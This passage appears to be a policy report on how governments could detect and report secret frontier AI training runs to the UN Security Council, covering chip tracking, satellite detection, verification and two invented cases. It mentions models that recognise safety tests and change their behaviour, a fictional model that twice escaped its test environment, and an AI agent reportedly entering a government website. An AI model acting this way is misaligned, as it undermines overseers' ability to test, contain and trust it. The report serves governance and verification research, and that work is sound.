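This argument takes a very broad view of self-defence. Training a model is not an armed attack, and the developers may intend no harm to anyone. The danger is also a forecast, and experts differ widely on it. Scher and colleagues cite many who put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. Any state that feared a rival's new technology could make a similar claim. The presumption about motive adds to the problem, because a secret training run no larger than DeepSeek-V3's would count as an attempt to build superintelligence.

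The closest precedent is Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's reactor, which the Security Council unanimously condemned. Scher and colleagues omit it from their list of precedents, which includes the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010, the 1998 bombing of Iraq, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025. These cases show that powerful states sometimes use force in this way and face few consequences, which is weak evidence that the law permits it.

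MIRI's draft agreement could not settle the question by itself, because obligations under the UN Charter override those under other treaties. Members might argue that each had consented in advance to strikes on its own territory by joining, although lawyers dispute how far a treaty can give such consent. That argument would not work against a country that had never joined.

Article 51 also requires a state to report any use of force in self-defence to the Security Council immediately. MIRI's drafts do not mention this duty, though they call for a public statement of the purpose, the targets and the conditions for stopping. A government that bombed a data centre without first telling the Council about the project would still have to report the bombing, and would then have to explain why it had not reported the project earlier.

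#### Striking a data centre

A government with a legal right to use force would also have to choose its targets lawfully. Early in 2026, strikes hit Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) explains that an attacker must do everything feasible before a strike to verify that the target is military. An attacker without enough information to show this must treat a data centre as civilian. A suspected training run might be in a data centre that also serves banks, hospitals and other customers, and outside intelligence might not show which machines it was using.

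The practical obstacles are greatest in the countries with the largest projects. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) doubts that states would resort to preventive war over AI. It notes that destroying a rival's programme might not be feasible, and that the leading AI countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons.

States might use less open methods, with or without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes how a state could escalate against a rival. It could begin with espionage, then use insiders or hackers to spoil the rival's training data or model. It could move on to open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants and, in dire circumstances, to wider hostilities.

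Scher and colleagues argue that spelling out when states may act makes deterrence clearer and lets the agreement restrain abuse. This is a reasonable argument for rules on sabotage, which governments may attempt anyway, but a weaker one for describing air strikes as self-defence, since a government could use that description to justify an attack it wanted to make for other reasons.

### Agencies modelled on the IAEA

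*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, monitor whether states and companies met them, and help share AI's benefits. The agency would grow out of cooperation between national AI safety institutes, and would try remote monitoring before sending auditors into data centres. Under a separate agreement, only states whose AI regulation the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips.

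The main penalty in that scheme is withholding chips, which the countries that make or export them could do without a Security Council vote. The United States already withholds some chips from China. The penalty would work well against a country that buys its chips abroad, but poorly against the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced chips, and less and less well against China as its own chip industry develops.

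In *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, comes closer to the IAEA's chain of referral. Gomes proposes chips that would produce signed records of large training runs for an international body to check. The body would look more closely if the computation did not match the operator's declaration, if reports did not arrive, or if a credible outsider raised an alarm.

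A first breach would bring compulsory repairs and closer monitoring. If breaches continued, the operator would lose its certification and its connection to the approved infrastructure. The body would refer serious or repeated cases to "a multilateral enforcement body", a step modelled on the IAEA Board's reports to the Security Council and the General Assembly. Gomes does not specify whether the enforcement body would be the Security Council. He acknowledges that states would still have to impose measures such as export controls.

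The referral would thus come after penalties the agency could apply itself. The IAEA has far fewer options before it turns to the Council. It can ask for explanations and inspections and suspend technical aid, but it cannot shut down centrifuges.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes chips with built-in limits on computation and licences that operators must renew. These measures are meant to prevent banned runs before any complaint arises, and blocking a run this way would not require a Security Council vote. One author works for the campaign group PauseAI.

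These technical controls are not ready. Gomes expects chips already in use to run for years with few or no such controls, and considers the methods for checking total training computation unsettled. He also worries that governments could use remote controls on chips to suppress research or commercial rivals. To reduce this risk, he would require several parties to jointly authorise any shutdown, which could bring back a form of veto.

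### What inspectors could count

The most common technical objection to an "IAEA for AI" is that inspectors would have nothing like uranium to measure. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges, measure isotopes and find traces of material, but AI abilities have no physical equivalent. Tests can show that a model can do something, but they cannot prove that it lacks a dangerous ability, and Rost cites research in which advanced models recognised about 80% of safety tests and changed their behaviour. Unlike a nuclear inspector, someone judging a very capable AI system might also need to be as capable as the system itself.

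Belfield argues that training a model takes physical resources, even though the finished model may be intangible. He estimated that, if past trends continued, the largest training run of 2030 could need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and five gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people uses. Many stages of the chip supply chain depend on one to three companies, while each controlled nuclear item has 6 to 59 manufacturers. The MIRI drafts also rely on measuring chips and computation instead of models' abilities.

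This is a good answer for a large run that developers are still preparing or carrying out. It does not help much once a model exists, because people can copy the model without leaving anything for inspectors to count. The measure also becomes less useful every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds a year. At that rate, after three years a run at the 10^24 FLOP limit could match one that previously needed about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

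MIRI would therefore let the Director-General lower the limits immediately, for up to thirty days without further approval, and would restrict research on better AI methods. Research restrictions are much harder to enforce than chip limits. A small team can work on algorithms with ordinary equipment, so a complaint about forbidden research might depend almost entirely on an insider. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved greatly or developers learned to spread training over many sites.

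*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists other common criticisms. Private companies play a much larger part in AI than they did in nuclear weapons. Governments do not share a view of the danger like the one that followed the bombing of Hiroshima. Critics also point to the IAEA's trouble getting its findings enforced.

Rost makes that last criticism more specific, rating the IAEA's accountability as "strong" because its inspectors can check physical facts, but its ability to correct violations as only "strained". The agency depends on the Security Council for enforcement, which permanent members can veto. Belfield considers the agency remarkably successful at agreeing on safeguards and detecting violations. Iran's record supports both judgments. An AI agency that could refer cases to the Council would probably be better at establishing facts than at getting the Council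 to act on them, and its findings would be most useful against countries that no permanent member wanted to protect.

### The politics of adoption

These drafts have no force unless governments adopt them, and Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to halt AI development. MIRI's *Summary* says, however, that policies often lack political support until a crisis, a near miss or a change in public opinion suddenly creates it.

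MIRI suggests that the two countries begin with a joint promise not to use AI for certain purposes, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then open secure channels between officials, exchange confidential information about their most powerful systems each year, and warn each other before large training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways to check them only after these steps, and other states would join the resulting agreement.

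The channel Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 fits part of the second stage. The White House's account included no promise to disclose systems or give notice of training runs. In the same week, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that international bodies should not build a global regulatory scheme. All these drafts would require one.

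## What a report about a secret AI project would meet in December 2026

None of the draft AI agreements is in force, so a government that suspected a secret project today would have to rely on the UN Charter's general rules and on evidence it had gathered itself. Only large data centres are hard to hide, and outsiders cannot reliably tell what the chips inside any data centre are computing.

### What outsiders could detect

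A handful of companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, so sales records are a good place to start looking for a secret project. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to their owners. They expect that further work could trace much of the rest and leave around a million chips unaccounted for, which gives a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Smuggling also makes chips harder to trace. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and one million H100s into China by 2025.

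Sales records show who bought chips, but not always which building they are in. Epoch AI's *Data Centers*, a public database, estimates the power and computing capacity of the largest sites from satellite images and building permits. The clearest sign of an AI data centre is its cooling equipment, because chips turn almost all their electricity into heat. Ten thousand H100s give off about 10 megawatts and need rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, yet they fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. Such a building stands out in the United States, where only 3% of commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower.

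Smaller clusters are harder to spot. The table combines the estimates of Koopmanschap and Barten with those of Scher and colleagues. It applies only to sites that nobody has disguised.

| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Power | Outward signs | Could outsiders find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW or more | Transmission lines, large cooling plant | Almost certainly |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | Probably |
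| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled units like a hospital's | Uncertain |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning | Probably not |

The 10,000-chip boundary is based mainly on one open study by the researcher Joshua Clymer. His software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better.

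Electricity records can help if the host country's utilities share them. But a large, steady load does not by itself identify an AI data centre, because aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines draw one too.

Deliberate concealment makes all of this harder. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although a site at the upper end would be hard to hide. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser examined the unusual option of building on the seabed in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026). Infrared satellites would probably miss such a site, except in shallow, calm water, because seawater would absorb the heat.

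But technicians could not easily reach the machines, and large training runs need constant repairs. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. The builders would also need cable-laying ships, which other governments can track because there are only about 60 in the world. Teague and his co-authors think a cheat would more likely choose an underground hall or a disguised industrial building. They find that satellites are most useful while a site is under construction, so an accuser has its best chance of finding a site before any training starts.

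#### Finding out what the chips are doing

Secrecy alone is weak evidence of a dangerous AI project, because ordinary data centres are often planned in secret too. For *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025), NBC News reviewed more than 30 proposed data centres in 14 American states and found that in most cases local officials had signed non-disclosure agreements and dealt with apparent shell companies. Epoch AI acknowledges in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that even a perfect analysis of a data centre might not reveal who uses it, because AI companies sometimes rent computing power under secret contracts.

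Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check what thousands of chips are doing over several months. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. These are likely to remain open to cheating until engineers make substantial progress. The other three depend on people, and governments could use them much sooner:

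- **Whistleblowers** can reveal any kind of violation, but only if someone on a secret project is willing to talk.
- **Interviews** can expose inconsistent stories, but some staff may lie well.
- **National intelligence** needs no cooperation from the accused, but other countries find it hard to check.

Today's best evidence about a secret project would therefore come from an insider, ideally one whose account matched sales records and satellite images. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful for international checks on clusters of 16 chips or more, but satellites as very useful only for clusters of 10,000 chips or more.

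#### Training size as a weakening signal

Even an accurate chip count is becoming a weaker guide to what a project's models can do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in a post on 4 December 2026 that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in models' abilities, and that public estimates of the computation used for Claude models had usually been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report on the post by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

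Kaplan was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed a shared speed limit based on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before developers train it further on particular tasks. Kaplan objected that further training can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost identical losses, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on an index of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have restricted it before the more capable o3. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

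So a government that based its accusation on the size of a training run could overlook a capable model or exaggerate the danger of an ordinary one. Chips are still worth counting, and Kaplan himself calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. He would add tests of finished models, checks on whether they can evade monitoring, and outside auditors working inside the companies. All of these need the developer's cooperation, which the people running a secret project would not give.

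### An invented case: the smelter in Ardania

Suppose that Ardania, a country with no permanent seat on the Council, has hidden 20,000 H100 chips in a closed aluminium smelter, and its neighbour Belmora finds out. This example applies real rules to two invented countries.

A smelter is a sensible hiding place because it already has heavy power lines. The chips would cost about $625 million at 2025 prices, so Ardania has bought them through several trading companies.

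Belmora's ambassador writes to the president of the Council under Article 35. Belmora could write alone, but it would do better to get other governments to sign too, and to claim only what they can all support. Denmark, Germany and Sweden set a useful precedent after explosions wrecked the Nord Stream gas pipelines under the Baltic Sea in 2022. They jointly told the Council that the explosions were deliberate, without naming a culprit. Teague and colleagues cite the episode to show how hard it is to establish who attacked something on the seabed.

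**The evidence.** Belmora encloses commercial satellite photographs of new cooling towers beside a smelter that no longer makes aluminium, shipping records for some of the chips, and a statement by a technician who has left the country. Together these make a strong case that a large AI data centre exists, but only the technician can describe what it is for.

**The vote to discuss it.** Putting the letter on the agenda takes nine votes, and no permanent member can veto it. Belmora could try to avoid a vote by asking for a meeting under the item the Council already uses for AI. If members were reluctant to meet in public, they could invite both countries to an informal interactive dialogue, a private format that the Council used to discuss AI on 2 September 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Belmora would probably get a hearing of some kind, since all five permanent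 members already take part in the Council's AI debates. If it sent its letter late in December, however, it might have to persuade new members all over again, because five of the ten elected members leave at the end of each year.

**Investigators.** The Council could send a team, but a permanent member friendly to Ardania could veto a formal investigation. Ardania could also refuse entry unless the Council acted under Chapter VII. If Ardania consented, the Secretary-General could assemble a team from national AI institutes, because no international inspectorate exists. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately with existing technology.

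Learning what the chips had already been used for would be much harder. Scher and Thiergart find that most ways of checking this need years of development. Even if Ardania handed over the finished model and its training logs, inspectors might not be able to tell how the model would behave, a problem Rost warns about for the most advanced systems.

**Orders.** If the Council found a threat to the peace, it could order Ardania to switch off the chips while investigators worked. It could also ban chip sales to Ardania, freeze the trading companies' assets and require other states to cut the site's network connections. Outsiders could partly check a shutdown, because the cooling towers would stop giving off heat. But Ardania might already have copied the model elsewhere.

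Security Council members have not agreed on when AI threatens the peace, so they would most likely discuss the report privately and ask for more information. The countries that make and export chips could cut off Ardania's supply without waiting for the Council.

### An invented case: the Corvane engineer

Corvane is an invented company based in a permanent member of the Security Council. It is using 50,000 chips in three rented data centres to train a new model, while saying publicly that it is only running its existing ones. Early versions of the new model have twice broken out of their test environment. An engineer copies the internal logs and goes abroad.

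Satellite images would be almost useless, because the three data centres are already publicly known and a busy one looks the same whatever Corvane is doing inside. The accusation would depend on the engineer's account and the logs, and a sceptic could call the logs forgeries. In 2003 the IAEA exposed the forged letters about uranium from Niger by comparing them with genuine ones, but in this case Corvane would hold the genuine records. Its landlords and chip suppliers could at least confirm how many machines it was renting.

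The engineer could not put the matter on the Council's agenda and would need a government willing to write the letter. An ally of the host country would be reluctant. In 2026, Australia did not go to the Council about the OpenAI agent that entered its government website. A rival might be eager to write, but other members would discount its word. The Secretary-General, who is no country's rival, could raise the matter under Article 99 but has no staff trained to authenticate the logs.

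If someone did write to the Council, the host country could not veto a discussion, though it could press other members to withhold their votes. The Council met on Iran in October 2026 even though Russia and China voted against holding the meeting, but Iran was already a familiar subject and neither Russia nor China was the accused. Venezuela's 2021 letter alleging a plot hatched in the United States led to no meeting. An accuser might get nine votes for a discussion of Corvane but could not count on them.

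A proposal to investigate would probably fail. In March 2023, after a press report blamed the United States for the Nord Stream explosions, Russia asked the Council to set up an international inquiry. Only Brazil and China voted with Russia, and the other twelve members abstained, so the proposal failed without a veto. In the Corvane case, the host country could veto an investigation. Nine members might get around that by creating a panel that only collected statements, as the Council did over Laos in 1959.

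The Council could not order anything the host country opposed, but the General Assembly would debate any veto and could recommend that states stop supplying the company.

The host government could do far more, since it could search Corvane's offices and data centres the next morning. A government that received the logs would therefore be wise to approach the host privately before writing to the Security Council. If the host was the United States or China, the other could use the AI incident channel the two countries announced in September 2026.

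That advice fails if the host government is running the project, through its army or an intelligence agency. A private warning would then go to the people responsible, and the engineer could be prosecuted for revealing state secrets. The Council would be no more able to act than before. Outsiders would have to rely on publicity, diplomatic pressure and their control over any chips or equipment the project still needed to buy.

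### Weeks of training, years of procedure

Timing would be a problem in either case. An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 floating-point operations (FLOP) per second in the 16-bit number format that developers often use for training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so 50% use is a reasonable assumption. At that rate, one chip performs about 4.28 × 10^19 FLOP a day, and a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft agreements, takes about 23,400 chip-days.

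A thousand chips would finish that run in about 23 days, and sixteen would need about four years. Scher and colleagues get half these times because they assume an 8-bit format in which the chip works twice as fast. Ardania's 20,000 chips would reach the limit in about 28 hours. Corvane's 50,000 would need 47 days for a run a hundred times larger. Most Claude models of 2026 stayed below that size.

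The table sets the 23-day run beside the time the Council took in earlier cases.

| From | To | Time | Complete 23-day runs in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea's first nuclear test, 2006 | Sanctions | 5 days | 0 |
| Sarin attack on Ghouta, 2013 | Order to Syria to give up chemical weapons | 37 days | 1 |
| IAEA report on Iran, 2006 | First sanctions | 322 days | 13 |
| Exposure of Natanz, 2002 | First sanctions on Iran | 4 years 4 months | 68 |
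| First referral of North Korea, 1993 | First sanctions | 13 years 6 months | 211 |

The Council acted quickly only after an explosion or a massacre that nobody could ignore. In the other cases, disputes over evidence, negotiations with the accused and waiting for permanent members to agree delayed it for years. Its procedures did not cause these delays. It met on the night of Hammarskjöld's letter about the Congo in 1960, and it could order a halt to a training run just as quickly.

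Iran and North Korea needed years to enrich uranium or separate plutonium, so a slow diplomatic response could still affect the outcome. With AI, the slow part comes before the training run, when developers buy chips and build or convert a site. A report made then would give the Council months instead of days to respond, but the accuser's only evidence would be chip purchases and an unfinished site.

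A late report would still have some value, because the Council could try to stop developers from training the model further, running it for users or passing it on. Those efforts would become hopeless only once copies had spread beyond the reach of every government willing to obey the Council's orders.

### Obstacles and replies

Ardania's ambassador would probably begin by pointing out that Ardania had broken no rule. Belmora could reply that the Council can find a threat to the peace even when no rule has been broken, as it did with Ebola in 2014, and could limit its request to a temporary halt.

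This answers the legal objection better than the political one. Members whose companies openly run larger projects would want to know what made this one worse. Belmora would do best to show that Ardania had lied about the site, or that a system trained there had already escaped.

A harder problem is that the leading developers are based in the United States and China, which can both veto Security Council action against themselves. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. Even a fully successful report about Ardania could therefore have no effect on the projects closest to building dangerous AI.

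A report could still draw publicity if a permanent member vetoed action, but publicity seldom stops a project that a great power considers vital. If the United States and China ever agreed to limit AI, the Council could more easily act on reports about other countries.

Distrust of secret intelligence, which Colin Powell's 2003 presentation deepened, is easier to manage. An accuser can build its case on material that anyone can check, and use secret intelligence only to decide where to look. This works better for AI than for many subjects. Satellite images can independently check incomplete public listings of data centres, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Belmora could give the Council coordinates, dates and shipping numbers, and other governments could repeat the work within days. Corvane's accuser would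 not have evidence that others could check this way.

The accused may also be a company whose government does not know what the company is training. The Council can order states to control private actors, as it did with resolution 1540, so a letter about Corvane could leave open whether the host government was to blame and ask it only to investigate and report back. That would give an embarrassed government a way to cooperate, but it would not help if the government had decided to protect the company.

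The last objection is that reporting could make matters worse. If Belmora announced that Ardania was close to a breakthrough, other countries might speed up their own projects or bomb the smelter. Data centres are already targets. After Iranian drones hit Amazon's sites in the Middle East in March 2026, Iran's state media said the Revolutionary Guards had targeted the one in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations, according to Brookings' *The National Security Implications of Building Frontier AI Data Centers Overseas*.

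The best reply is that governments able to bomb a data centre can usually find it themselves, and that a public complaint gives the accused a chance to open the site before anyone attacks. Belmora could also lower the risk by showing the exact location only to Council members and the Secretary-General. It has a weaker answer to the danger of a race. A government that learned its rival was ahead might decide it had to catch up, and nothing in the Charter would prevent that. A private approach to the accused is therefore usually the better first step, provided the accuser sets a short deadline and keeps its letter to the Council ready.

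### Where alarms go now

AI companies that find something alarming today go to their own government. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they did not name the algorithms or publish their methods.

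They had a good reason for this order, since a warning to all fifteen Council members would have reached several governments with strong incentives to exploit the flaws before anyone could fix them. Neither company was reporting a secret project, but an American company that discovered a dangerous training run, whether its own or a competitor's, would very likely follow the same route. It already has contacts in Washington, where officials can act within hours and keep a secret. The US government would then decide whether to tell other countries, and it could veto any Council action.
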